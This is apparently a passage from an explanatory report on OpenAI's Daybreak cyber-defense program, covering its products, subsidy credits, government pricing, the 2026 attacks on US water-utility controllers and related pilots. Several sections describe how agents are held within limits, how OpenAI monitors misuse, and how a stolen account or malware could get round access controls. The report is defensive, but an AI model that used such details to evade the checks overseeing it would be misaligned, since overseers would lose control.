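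### Defense Factory and Daybreak Red Team

The portal example is a single project, but OpenAI's Defense Factory design, which it published in the week of the September pledge, makes the same work continuous. Its agents use an organization's existing security and engineering tools, and OpenAI presented it as an architecture that others could adapt. It helps most where engineers already keep their code in one place, test it automatically and can release a fix quickly, but few small towns work that way.

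On 12 November OpenAI announced a product with almost the same name, Daybreak Defense Factory. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026), it analyzes vulnerabilities and prepares patches to reduce the backlog. Developers can examine, test and adjust each patch before adding it to their software. The September design is free to copy, but readers have to build the system themselves. The product should save much of that work, although someone still has to know the code well enough to judge a patch.

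OpenAI announced Daybreak Red Team, a product that runs penetration tests on web applications, the same day. Daybreak Red, despite the similar name, is an access tier. In Red Team, one agent coordinates the test. Others study the source code and how the application works, look for routes an attacker could take, and check whether the vulnerabilities along them are exploitable. Reviewing agents then examine the results.

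Red Team can also review findings from other sources, such as automatic code scanners and outside researchers, and identify which ones deserve attention. Once developers have a patch, the agents can test whether it stops the attack. The agents work in isolated environments, and a control system called Guardian checks that they stay within the agreed limits.

This product would suit the invented utility's portal because it could look for attacks that combine several small flaws. For now, OpenAI offers it only to selected customers and keeps a waiting list for others. Because it tests web applications, it would not help protect a pump controller with no web interface.

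Both products are for application security teams, which secure an organization's software. Most frontline defenders have no such team. At the November event, Brockman argued that companies will be only as secure as the frontier model they defend themselves with, and the way they use it. If he is right, Blue customers are at some disadvantage, because the newest models still apply standard refusals to their security work. For a small utility, though, how it uses the model probably matters more than how new the model is. An older model can still help it close a forgotten test site if someone reads the findings.

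### The Daybreak Defense Network

Organizations can also get help from Daybreak models without applying for access themselves, by buying a product or service from a company in the Daybreak Defense Network. Suppose a county already pays a company to watch its computer network overnight. If that company joins the Defense Network, its software can send suspicious activity to a Daybreak model and give the results to an analyst, who calls the county if something is wrong.

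In August, OpenAI said in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that it wanted the models inside the products and security operations that defenders already depend on. Companies apply to take part, and if a company's plans suit the program, OpenAI assigns engineers to help it build and check its product, including the safeguards. The company can then launch the product. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber and Expands Its Daybreak Security Program* (2026), a company blog post from August, lists IBM, Accenture, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare, PwC and KPMG among the participants.

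This separate route exists because ordinary Daybreak customers may not resell their access, build it into a product or share it with outsiders. The restriction could affect small towns that share an IT contractor, because a contractor with its own Daybreak approval can't pass its access on to them. It is less clear whether the contractor could use the models itself to test a town's systems. OpenAI permits work on other people's systems with their explicit permission, but also says that Daybreak is for internal use only.

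The September count of more than 35 partner products and services gives little indication of how many a small utility could afford, and not every partner has a product to sell. Mani Sundaram, who runs the security business at the internet company Akamai, praised GPT-5.5's early results in a comment on OpenAI's partner page, but said the company still looked forward to evaluating the model as a way to strengthen Akamai's products.

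OpenAI has not said that recipients can spend their credits on partner products. Each partner sets its own prices and bills its customers directly. OpenAI's description of the $1 billion mentions "partnerships," so the company could pay for partners' use of its models and ask them to charge frontline defenders less, but it has not announced such an arrangement. A town that buys a partner's product should expect to pay for it from its own budget.

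### Which tools the subsidy covers

OpenAI promised subsidized access to "Daybreak cyber models and products" but didn't specify the products. The tasks it listed were reviewing old code, analyzing suspicious activity, finding, validating, and ranking vulnerabilities, and developing and testing fixes. The mainline models in Daybreak Blue can do most of these tasks.

It is less clear whether the credits pay for Codex Security. A banner on OpenAI's main Daybreak page offers "$1 billion in Daybreak credits for defenders", and the text below it describes Codex Security as part of Daybreak. This suggests that the credits cover it, but the same text also includes partner companies in Daybreak, and their products are the least likely to accept OpenAI's credits.

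| Tool | Does the subsidy cover it? |
|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue models | Yes, as part of Daybreak access |
| Daybreak Red models | Yes in general terms, but recipients need Red approval, and OpenAI has not confirmed GPT-6 Cyber |
| Codex | Probably, as a way to use the models, but OpenAI has not confirmed it |
| Codex Security | Probably, but OpenAI has not confirmed it |
| Daybreak Defense Factory | Not confirmed |
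| Daybreak Red Team | Not confirmed |
| Partner products and services | Not confirmed |

OpenAI gave API credits after the summer's water attacks. Codex accepts either an API key or a ChatGPT login, with separate Daybreak settings for each. If the new credits work only through the API, a technician who signs in to Codex with the town's ChatGPT account might not be able to use them.

The $50,000 credits for AWS customers are clearer on this point because they are specifically for Daybreak models on Amazon Bedrock. Both tiers have been available on Bedrock since August, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). In late November, OpenAI's instructions for Bedrock listed GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6 Cyber for Red, but not GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were added to Blue on Bedrock later.

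## Who can apply and what governments pay

Organizations can ask OpenAI for credits to reduce the cost of using Daybreak. Government bodies can also buy at half price under an agreement OpenAI made in September with the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government. Either way, an organization also needs OpenAI's permission to use the Daybreak models.

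### The priority groups

OpenAI's US priority list covers water, wastewater and electric utilities; state and local governments; community and regional banks; nonprofits; and open-source maintainers. It also includes other organizations with limited security resources, so groups it doesn't name may still qualify.

OpenAI has published no limit on budget, staff or customers for any of these groups. A regional bank with thousands of employees and a village water system with one part-time operator both fit the list, and OpenAI hasn't explained how it would choose between them. In the week of the pledge, it held its second meeting with utilities. The participants came from 40 states and the District of Columbia and together served more than half of the US population, so they must have included large utilities.

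OpenAI also invites "supporting organizations" to apply but doesn't define the term. A state association that helps small water systems might qualify, although Daybreak customers are not allowed to pass their access on to anyone else.

Hospitals are not on the priority list. OpenAI names health systems only near the end of its announcement, as an example of frontline defenders, and mentions public hospitals as members of the MS-ISAC. A hospital could still apply under another category, since many US hospitals are nonprofits and the federal government counts health care as critical infrastructure. Errol Weiss is the chief security officer of the Health Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Health-ISAC), through which health organizations warn each other about attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he welcomed subsidized access as a way to bring essential security capabilities to the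 "last mile", and that defenders in health care would work with OpenAI. But OpenAI has not announced a share of the credits for hospitals, so a small hospital can't assume it will get the same priority as a water system.

### Asking for credits

The credits form is an expression of interest. OpenAI asks applicants what their organization protects and how credits could help its team find, prioritize and fix vulnerabilities. The hypothetical utility could answer that it serves 9,000 households with one IT technician and wants to check its old billing portal.

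OpenAI tells applicants to leave out vulnerabilities, confidential information and sensitive security details. This would rule out mentioning, for example, that a utility's website lets customers see each other's bills. OpenAI gives no reason, but a collection of applications with such details would show which utilities are poorly defended and how to break into them.

OpenAI also warns that filling in the form does not guarantee eligibility, funding, model access, "partner services" or a particular timeline. The partner services are presumably those of the Daybreak Defense Network, though OpenAI has not confirmed that credits can pay for them.

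OpenAI does not appear to have published a deadline, a usual waiting time or the way it ranks applications. An organization that applies in early December has about three months before OpenAI's target date for using up the credits, and it may spend some of that time waiting for approval to use the models.

### Getting permission to use the models

Credits pay for model use but don't give applicants access to the models. OpenAI has separate forms for credits and Daybreak access, and it hasn't explained whether applicants who receive credits must still file the access form. OpenAI also says that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

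OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out the procedure for organizations. The applicant completes an intake form, and OpenAI may ask about its security capabilities, the defensive work it plans and the OpenAI account it will use. Persona, an identity verification company, then emails the contact person to begin a "Know Your Business" check, meant to confirm that the organization is what it claims to be. The contact person could mistake this email for phishing, since it asks for official details and comes from a company they may not know, so whoever fills in the form should tell them to expect it.

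After Persona's check, OpenAI makes its own assessment. If it approves the organization, it specifies which tier, models, users and account the approval covers. An administrator then has to turn Daybreak on for those users.

OpenAI decides what to grant by considering the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A security company can protect millions of people by repairing a widely used program, whereas a water utility's repairs to its own portal protect its own customers. OpenAI has not published how much weight it gives this last factor or whether it applies it less strictly to organizations seeking credits.

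OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* requires approval and setup separate from Blue's, and an organization must make its staff use single sign-on, which means logging in through the organization's own central system. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. A small utility without a central login system would have to set one up before it could use Red, and the credits would not cover the cost.

Individuals can apply for Blue but usually not for Red. Access to Blue is useful to independent researchers and to open-source maintainers, whose projects often have no organization behind them. An individual must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key.

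### The physical key

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly to a phone. It holds a secret that never leaves the device. When the owner signs in, the website sends a challenge, and the key uses the secret to sign a reply that works only for that website's address. A thief who lures the owner to a fake login page can't use the key's reply to take over the account, as they could with a password typed into the same page.

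OpenAI tightened this rule over the summer. It first planned to require individuals using its most capable cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter login setting, from 1 June. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* reported that users could satisfy the setting with a passkey stored in software, and that organizations could instead vouch for their own phishing-resistant logins. OpenAI then decided to require hardware passkeys from 1 September, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. Existing individual users had until 1 October to comply.

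Under the rules OpenAI listed in late November, an individual needs two secure ways to sign in. At least one must be a physical key that meets the FIDO2 standard, and the other can be a passkey on a phone. OpenAI's *advanced account security* describes a setting that turns off passwords. It also blocks account recovery by email or text message, since a thief may control the owner's email or phone number.

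The drawback is that the owner can get locked out too. Someone who loses every sign-in method can use a saved recovery key and then has to wait 48 hours. If the recovery keys are also lost, the account may be lost permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't restore it. A maintainer who works alone would do well to buy a second physical key and keep it somewhere else.

These rules apply to personal accounts. A technician whose employer manages the account generally can't turn on Advanced Account Security and has to get access through the organization.

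### Monitoring and privacy

OpenAI announced stricter controls with GPT-6 Cyber in November. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that customers must do more to prove their identity and secure their accounts. The model also contacts OpenAI more often about high-risk requests, and OpenAI watches more closely for signs of the model breaking rules.

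The week before, OpenAI had begun telling people who used Daybreak Blue through personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some objected that they would be training a competitor to their businesses. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, told Johnson that the company had since clarified that users could still opt out of training. He said OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse of its models.

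OpenAI can still examine Daybreak sessions for signs of misuse when a customer opts out of training. Daybreak approval doesn't include "zero data retention", so a customer that needs OpenAI not to store its requests at all must arrange that separately. A utility should settle this before it uploads code or network settings. Another reason to use an organizational account is that OpenAI doesn't train its models on business data from ChatGPT Enterprise.

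At the same launch, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Red organization and extended early Astra access to individual researchers as well as organizations in Blue, Riley reported. OpenAI does not appear to have published how a utility joins the new Red group for critical infrastructure, or whether the group's members can pay with credits.

### The risk of stolen accounts

OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers because of concern that it could make attacks much more powerful if the wrong people used it, according to Shao. The credits seem to increase that risk by adding accounts that a thief could steal at organizations with little money for security. Some of these organizations have already lost control of their systems, including several US water utilities where attackers locked operators out of their networks in July.

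The objection is fairly weak for Blue accounts. Blue barely changes how the models respond to requests that resemble an attack, so someone who wanted help writing an attack would gain almost nothing by stealing a Blue account instead of buying a subscription. Blue does make it easier to search code for flaws without interruption, which helps attackers as well as defenders, but attackers can do the same with open-weight models.

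A stolen Red account would be much more useful to a thief, because GPT-5.6 Cyber completed nearly all the attack-like requests in OpenAI's test. That is why the separate approval and the central login matter. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires API requests to come from approved networks by default, so a thief outside those networks couldn't use a copied API key, the string of characters that identifies a customer's software. OpenAI lists no such default for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

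None of these rules helps much if the thief already controls a computer inside the organization. Malware on a technician's laptop can send requests from the approved network after the technician signs in with a physical key. OpenAI would then have to detect the misuse through its monitoring, and it has published no figures on how often it succeeds.

OpenAI also found a technical fault in its identity verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologized but did not say how many accounts were involved or whether anyone had obtained access improperly.

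For a town, the more serious loss may be the contents of the account. A history of Codex sessions can include the town's source code, its network settings and a list of unfixed flaws. A thief could use that list without a Daybreak model. Fixing flaws soon after the model finds them and limiting who in the organization can see the results both reduce this risk.

### Half price for governments

OpenAI and GSA announced their agreement on 10 September, a week after the pledge. It runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028. OpenAI waives its normal license fee of $15 per user per month and takes 50% off usage (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, OpenAI, 2026). Federal, state, local and tribal governments can buy on these terms, and GSA lists no minimum order or spending commitment.

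OpenAI added a cybersecurity policy to the deal, promising to approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue at half the standard commercial price. Governments can also request Red, but at full price. A review with GPT-6 Sol that costs a bank $70 would therefore cost a town $35, while a $700 review with GPT-6 Cyber would cost them both the same.

Access to Blue still depends on verification. A city or county should have little trouble showing that it is a government. Some water utilities belong to cities, while others are independent public districts, private companies or cooperatives, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how it classifies them. A water system that had been using $3,300 a month in credits would pay about $20,000 a year to continue with Blue if it qualified for the government price, and about $40,000 at list price if it didn't.

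The new terms may cost federal agencies more than the old ones. Under a deal from August 2025, each participating agency paid $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, according to MeriTalk. That deal ended on 30 September. Robles (2026), in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*, described the change as a move from a flat fee to usage-based pricing. Towns had no access to the $1 offer, so for them the agreement is simply a discount.

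GSA later made a similar deal with Anthropic. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported that federal agencies would get 40% off the use of Claude models, again with no minimum purchase. OpenAI's larger discount may not make its models cheaper to use, because the two companies charge different list prices and their models may need different numbers of tokens for the same job.

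There is no flat fee, so a town's bill depends on how much its staff and their agents use the models. An agent left running over a weekend could strain a small IT budget. OpenAI promises usage estimates, spending controls and buying advice, as well as webinars and an expanded Government Academy. The Academy is for public servants in general, and OpenAI says the goal is to make them confident users of AI. Someone who needs help fixing a security flaw would get more from OpenAI's separate training for Blue users or from the MS-ISAC pilot.

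GSA's summary of the agreement contains a few more terms. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) lists most-favored pricing, which usually obliges a seller to match any better price it gives a comparable customer. OpenAI must also give GSA data on usage and savings, and the agreement includes a progress check after one year, long after the target date for using the credits.

### Credits or half price for one town

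A town can apply for credits and buy at half price, but the two offers differ in how much it can count on.

| | Credits | Government agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets it | Applicants that OpenAI selects | Verified federal, state, local and tribal governments |
| Price of Blue | Free or reduced; OpenAI has not published the rate | Half the standard price |
| Price of Red | Free or reduced, if the credits cover it | Standard price |
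| Period | OpenAI wants recipients to use them by early March 2027 | 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 |

Suppose a town uses $1,000 of Daybreak Blue a month at list price. Under the government agreement it pays $500 a month, or $13,500 over the full 27 months. That saves it $13,500 compared with list price. If OpenAI also gives the town credits that cover all its use from October to the end of February, it pays nothing for those five months and $500 a month for the remaining 22, a total of $11,000. The credits save it another $2,500.

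In this example, the town received $5,000 in credits but saved only $2,500, because it could have bought the same use at half price. A nonprofit or a small bank, which can't use the government agreement, would have saved the full $5,000. The town's figure assumes that OpenAI deducts from the credits at list price. If it deducts at the town's half price instead, the credits would last ten months and save the town the full $5,000, provided it had that long to use them. OpenAI has not published which method it uses or whether a town can combine the offers.

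Credits could be worth more for Red, where the town gets no discount, but few small towns will have the approval or staff to use Red. A town has little reason to wait for a decision on credits before using Blue for ordinary work, because at half price, a review of 500,000 lines of code costs less than an hour of a contractor's time. The town may still need a purchase order and approval to spend the money, which free credits might avoid.

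OpenAI has not said whether the government discounts count toward the $1 billion. If they do, OpenAI could meet part of the pledge through ordinary sales to governments. For example, if governments used Blue worth $200 million at list price by early March, they would pay $100 million and receive $100 million in discounts. Those discounts would cover a tenth of the pledge even if OpenAI approved no applications for credits.

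## Water utilities after the July 2026 attacks

A little over five weeks before OpenAI pledged $1 billion, attackers began locking US water utilities out of the computers that run their pumps and valves. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and help, and later said its $1 billion commitment built on that support.

### What the attackers did

The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and switch equipment on and off. A controller at a water tower, for example, starts a pump when the tank runs low and stops it when the tank is full. The operator monitors it on a screen that may be miles away, often over a cellular connection.

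Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents between 27 and 30 July, according to the FBI and Environmental Protection Agency's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers connected over the internet to two older models of Rockwell Automation controller, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. They changed a controller's network address, so the operator's screen could no longer connect to it, and set a password that kept the operator from changing the address back.

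The damage depended on what the controller did. If it only reported a tank's level, staff could no longer see it. If it ran a pump, they could also lose the use of the pump unless they could work it by hand. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure. Losing pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. At least one organization also found changes to the control programs at several of its sites.

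The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2026), reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Cybersecurity Dive also reported several temporary water shutoffs. By 4 August the attacks had reached at least a dozen states but had not caused widespread disruption to water supplies or treatment, according to ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026).

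In late August, CISA said it had seen attacks on "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the sector during July, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. Some headlines reported this as 100 water systems, which sounds like 100 utilities, but one utility can have several exposed systems. The figure also includes every system the attackers targeted, and they may not have disrupted all of them.

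Attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to News Radio KOTA's *Texas becomes testing ground for new defense* (2026). Alger (2026), in *100+ Internet-Exposed Water Systems Faced Cyberattacks Last Month*, also lists Alabama, Michigan, New Jersey and South Dakota among the states with confirmed attacks. Still, the attackers reached a tiny share of the country's public water systems, which number 152,000 according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. That total is three times the number of community systems because it includes places such as schools and campgrounds with their own supply.

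### Who the attackers may have been

Officials suspect that hackers backed by Iran carried out the attacks, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. The FBI and EPA did not say who was responsible in their July notice, and in late August TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* still described the attribution as uncertain.

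The suspicion rests partly on timing. On 22 July, five days before the first of these incidents, federal agencies updated a warning about an Iranian-affiliated group that was attacking controllers in water, energy and local government. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and other agencies, describes how the group used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to exposed controllers, copy their control programs and alter them. Some of the changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without the operators knowing. In an earlier campaign that began in November 2023, a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 devices.

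The late-July attacks were mostly cruder, and they hit Rockwell models that the agencies had not listed in the earlier campaign. The two mainly share a method of entry that anyone who finds an exposed controller can use, so the resemblance is fairly weak evidence about who was responsible.

### How they got in

Many of the controllers were connected directly to cellular modems with no firewall or gateway in between (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*). Some probably had no password either, since the FBI and EPA say the attackers turned password protection on. CISA told utilities to take controllers off the internet, enable passwords and replace default ones.

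Some utilities may not have known about the connection. CISA warned that operators, vendors and contractors had installed modems that might not show up in records or routine scans. It advised even utilities with mature security to check for them. The FBI and EPA also noticed that contractors had given several victims similar network setups. An attacker who got into one of these networks could use the same method against the contractor's other customers.

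The attacks did not require a newly discovered flaw or an AI model, and neither agency notice mentions either. They fit Sanabria's observation that attackers can still get in through old, known weaknesses. AI could make future attacks easier, though, for example by helping attackers search the internet for exposed controllers. Brian Calkin of the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs the MS-ISAC, told Cybersecurity Dive that scanning for weaknesses and automating attacks "used to take real skill and time".

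### OpenAI's emergency offer

The offer consisted of free API credits, Daybreak access and technical assistance. OpenAI says teams were able to use the support to review code and system configurations, validate findings, develop patches and confirm fixes. The water systems kept serving their communities during this work.

OpenAI didn't name any state or utility, or say how many accepted the offer or how much of the $1 million they used. No utility or state appears to have confirmed the account publicly. A utility that has just been attacked has good reason not to advertise its weaknesses, so this silence is not strong evidence against the account. But OpenAI is still the only source for the one case in which it says its program has already helped water systems.

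OpenAI also doesn't say whether the patches were for controllers, office software or something else. The federal notices describe controllers that were open to the internet and poorly protected by passwords, and a patch would not change either problem. The configuration reviews sound more relevant, since checking a modem's settings could reveal that it accepts connections from anywhere.

The $1 million offer was small for an emergency in a dozen states. Split equally, it would come to about $83,000 per state, or $10,000 each for 100 exposed systems. That $10,000 would buy a lot of model use but only 40 hours of a specialist's time at $250 an hour.

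### What a model can fix at a water plant

A model is most useful when the problem is in something it can read. This includes source code, such as that of the invented utility's billing portal, as well as firewall rules, modem settings and controller programs. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to compare each controller's running program with a known good copy. If a technician exports both, a model could list the differences and explain, for example, that one disables a high-water alarm.

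The rest of the work is physical or needs someone's decision. The table sets the two side by side for the problems the federal agencies described and, for comparison, for a flaw in a utility's own software.

| Problem | What a model could do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Controller exposed through a modem | Read the settings and identify open connections | Find the modem, install a gateway and check that alarms still get through |
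| Missing or default password | Spot it in exported settings and draft instructions | Set a new password at each site and store it safely |
| Altered control program | Compare it with a clean copy | Decide which changes are legitimate and reload the program |
| Controller that no longer gets updates | Help rank the replacements by risk | Buy and install a new one while keeping the water running |
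| Flaw in the utility's own software | Find it, test it and draft a patch | Review and install the patch |

Credits pay for the middle column. Suppose the invented utility has 12 remote sites, each with a modem. Its technician gives GPT-6 Sol 500,000 tokens of settings and manuals, and the model writes 100,000 tokens of findings and instructions. The input and output together cost $2 at list price. If a gateway costs $800 and a contractor spends four hours at each site at $100 an hour, the repairs cost $14,400. These figures are also invented, but they would have to be off by a factor of thousands for credits to cover most of the bill.

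Old controllers are the hardest case because manufacturers don't publish security patches for models they no longer support. An AI model might still find a flaw in the controller's software, but the utility usually couldn't repair it. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to replace or isolate such equipment, and to add other protections if they can't do so right away.

Utilities can take some of the most effective measures without a computer. Many controllers have a key switch that blocks changes to the program when turned to the "run" position. The FBI and EPA also tell utilities to practice running their equipment by hand, so that they can keep water flowing during a lockout.

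### The shortage of people

When OpenAI launched the program, Axios pointed out that better tools and training don't end the shortage of workers who understand physical systems. Closing the wrong connection in an office may cut off a printer, but at a water plant it could silence the alarm that warns the night operator of an overflowing tank.

Many small utilities already employ someone who knows the physical system very well. An operator who has run a plant for 20 years knows which pumps can stop for an hour. That person may lack knowledge of networks, but a model can supply much of it. It can explain a modem's settings in plain language, write instructions for that particular device and answer questions when the screen doesn't match the manual. The EPA says that improvements often involve new procedures rather than expensive equipment, so even systems with limited technical resources can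 greatly improve their defenses.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents can handle the technical side. Alias Robotics, which develops an open-source framework for security agents, entered one in a 2025 operational technology contest run by the security company Dragos. Alias found that its agent could match or beat expert human teams early in an incident, but had trouble sustaining the work over several days. However, Alias was evaluating its own product, and mistakes in the contest could not disrupt a real water supply.

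The reply is convincing for closing a known exposure but less so for redesigning a plant's network, where a plausible but wrong instruction could do harm and the operator might not recognize the mistake. It also doesn't address the operator's lack of time. In a small town, the same person may repair leaks, test the water and answer the phone. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported growing support after the attacks for minimum security standards and more funding for utilities. Both address the lack of time and money more directly than credits do.

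A utility could also get more from the credits by having its contractor use them. If one contractor built the same insecure setup for 30 towns, correcting its standard design would help all 30. But Daybreak's internal-use rule might keep the contractor from checking its customers' networks. A utility without technical staff may do better with the MS-ISAC pilot, which includes water systems and offers hands-on assistance.

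### Project Watershed 250

On 31 August, three days before OpenAI's pledge, the federal government and Texas launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that brings security companies to Texas water utilities at no cost. A White House official told Fox News Digital, in a story carried by News Radio KOTA, that the project had been in preparation since the previous year and was not a response to the summer's attacks.

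The companies first use red teaming to look for weaknesses in a utility's network, then help strengthen it. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026) promises assessments, "hands-on remediation support" and new defensive measures. The state agency oversees the work, with the EPA and CISA as federal partners.

*Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) lists 13 participating companies. They are the cloud providers AWS, Google and Microsoft, the AI developer Reflection AI, the engineering company Parsons and eight security companies: Abnormal AI, Cloudflare, Dragos, Forescout, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, Tenable and Zscaler. OpenAI was not among them at the launch and does not appear to have announced joining since. Its models could still be involved indirectly, because Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks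 belong to the Daybreak Defense Network and AWS sells access to Daybreak models, but none of the launch announcements mentions such use.

| | Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Project Watershed 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | OpenAI | White House cyber office, with Texas Cyber Command |
| Place | United States first, then partner countries | Texas, with possible expansion |
| Period | OpenAI wants the credits used by early March 2027 | Six months from 31 August 2026 |
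| Main help | Subsidized model use, with training and technical support | Security tests and hands-on repairs |
| Price to a utility | Free or reduced; OpenAI has not published the rate | Free |

Watershed 250 seems better suited to the weakness behind the July attacks. A utility with a forgotten modem needs someone to find it and put a gateway in front of the controller, and the pilot is meant to provide that kind of help. Dragos, for one, specializes in industrial systems. A utility nervous about sharing its network settings can also keep them on site by running Reflection AI's open-weight models on its own computers, whereas a utility that uses Daybreak sends them to OpenAI or a cloud provider.

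Hands-on help is harder to scale, however. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and over 3,000 wastewater plants, and the organizers gave no target for how many they would reach. If the companies helped 100 water systems in six months, they would cover just over 1% of the state's total. OpenAI can give thousands of utilities access to a model much faster, but many may have nobody to carry out its advice.

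### Developments since September

*White House plans to take water cyber pilot into other sectors* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 September that the government wanted to extend the approach beyond water. Neither OpenAI nor Texas Cyber Command appears to have published a count of the water utilities it has helped since then.

OpenAI devoted part of its November announcement of GPT-6 Cyber to critical infrastructure, but the model's main published results concern Linux and Firefox. The Linux findings are somewhat relevant to water systems because many industrial modems and gateways run Linux. In one case, attackers in the Iranian-affiliated campaign installed remote-access software on a victim's modem. An attacker with only limited access to a Linux-based modem could use a flaw of the kind GPT-6 Cyber found to take full control of it.

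But a fix in Linux reaches a modem at a pump station only if the modem's manufacturer includes it in an update and someone at the utility knows the modem is there and installs the update.

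## Training and support through the MS-ISAC pilot

OpenAI is testing one remedy for the shortage of skilled staff in a pilot with the MS-ISAC. Many US governments already rely on the MS-ISAC for warnings about cyberattacks and help responding to them. Pilot participants get training and hands-on help along with Daybreak access. But the MS-ISAC lost all its federal funding in 2025 and has since lost most of its members and some of its staff.

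### What CIS and the MS-ISAC do

CIS publishes security advice that any organization can follow. Its Critical Security Controls are a prioritized list of protective measures, and its Benchmarks explain how to set up particular products safely. The MS-ISAC, a division of CIS, works directly with governments. Its members include cities, counties, school districts, libraries, public hospitals, police departments and utilities. If one county faces an unfamiliar attack, MS-ISAC staff help it respond, and they alert the other members. They also analyze data from nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors and about 400,000 protected devices on members' networks.

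For about 20 years, federal money let governments join the MS-ISAC for free. In March 2025, CISA cut $10 million, about half of the MS-ISAC's budget, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). The rest of the federal money stopped on 30 September 2025, when CISA's cooperative agreement with CIS expired. CISA called this a "planned end" and said it would support governments directly with grants, free scanning tools and regional advisers. CIS, which had been spending about $1 million a month of its own money to keep the services running, began charging for membership on 1 October.

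MS-ISAC membership fell about 70%, from 18,574 to 5,618, by mid-June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure affected nearly 500 local organizations. Kentucky left after deciding that membership wasn't worth the cost. CIS cut MS-ISAC staff and automated some of their work, so new members now take a self-guided website tour instead of a welcome session with a person.

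There are some signs of recovery. By November, 16 states had memberships covering every level of government within their borders. According to *Cybersecurity Grant Funding* by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the Federal Emergency Management Agency confirmed in June that governments can spend federal cybersecurity grants on individual CIS services. CIS also says the grants can now pay for membership.

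The losses matter because the governments that couldn't afford the new fee are among those OpenAI most wants to reach, and a pilot that recruits only paying members would miss many of them. CIS makes exceptions for small governments. Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026) reported in February that those with annual budgets under $25 million could apply for a free first year, and that MS-ISAC Connect would let others attend events and use its data without paying dues. But in June, only 254 of the 1,592 members in that budget group were receiving free or discounted membership.

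CIS describes the pilot's participants as "including" MS-ISAC members, so governments that have left MS-ISAC might also be able to take part. CIS hasn't explained how current or former members can join the pilot.

### How few people local governments have

In a CIS survey, 80% of participants had fewer than five employees dedicated to security. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* presents this as a 2024 figure for local governments, but it appears to come from CIS's 2023 Nationwide Cybersecurity Review. StateScoop's original story applied the figure to all participants, including state agencies.

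The difference is probably small. In the following year's review, 85% of the 4,151 participants were local, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2025). If the 2023 mix was similar, between 76% and 94% of local participants had fewer than five security employees. The lower figure assumes that all non-local participants had teams that small, and the higher figure assumes that none did. The true share is likely in the upper part of the range because state governments tend to have larger teams. In a 2024 survey of state security chiefs, only 4% had teams of fewer than five people, down from 16% in 2020, CIO Influence reported.

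"Fewer than five" can also mean one or none. Tyler Scarlotta of CIS told StateScoop that a city or county office may have a single IT or security employee, whose everyday tasks leave little time to formalize security practices. A week of training would take that person away from their other work.

More staff doesn't guarantee good security either. State governments have larger teams than local governments, but only 46% of them met CIS's benchmark for mature security practices in the 2023 review, compared with 35% of local governments. States also have far more systems to protect.

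### The AI Cyber Defense Pilot

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) and OpenAI announced the pilot on 3 September, the day of the $1 billion pledge. CIS (2026) said the pilot would bring together state, local, tribal and territorial governments and critical infrastructure operators, with participants varying in size, region and security maturity. OpenAI describes the participants as an "initial group" of public sector and water system defenders. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the pilot would last six months.

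Participants use OpenAI's technology to find possible weaknesses, validate them, rank them by urgency and arrange repairs. CIS wants to learn whether AI helps participants detect risks sooner, set better priorities and keep up with basic security work. The pilot follows the CIS Critical Security Controls, but CIS hasn't said which ones it will emphasize.

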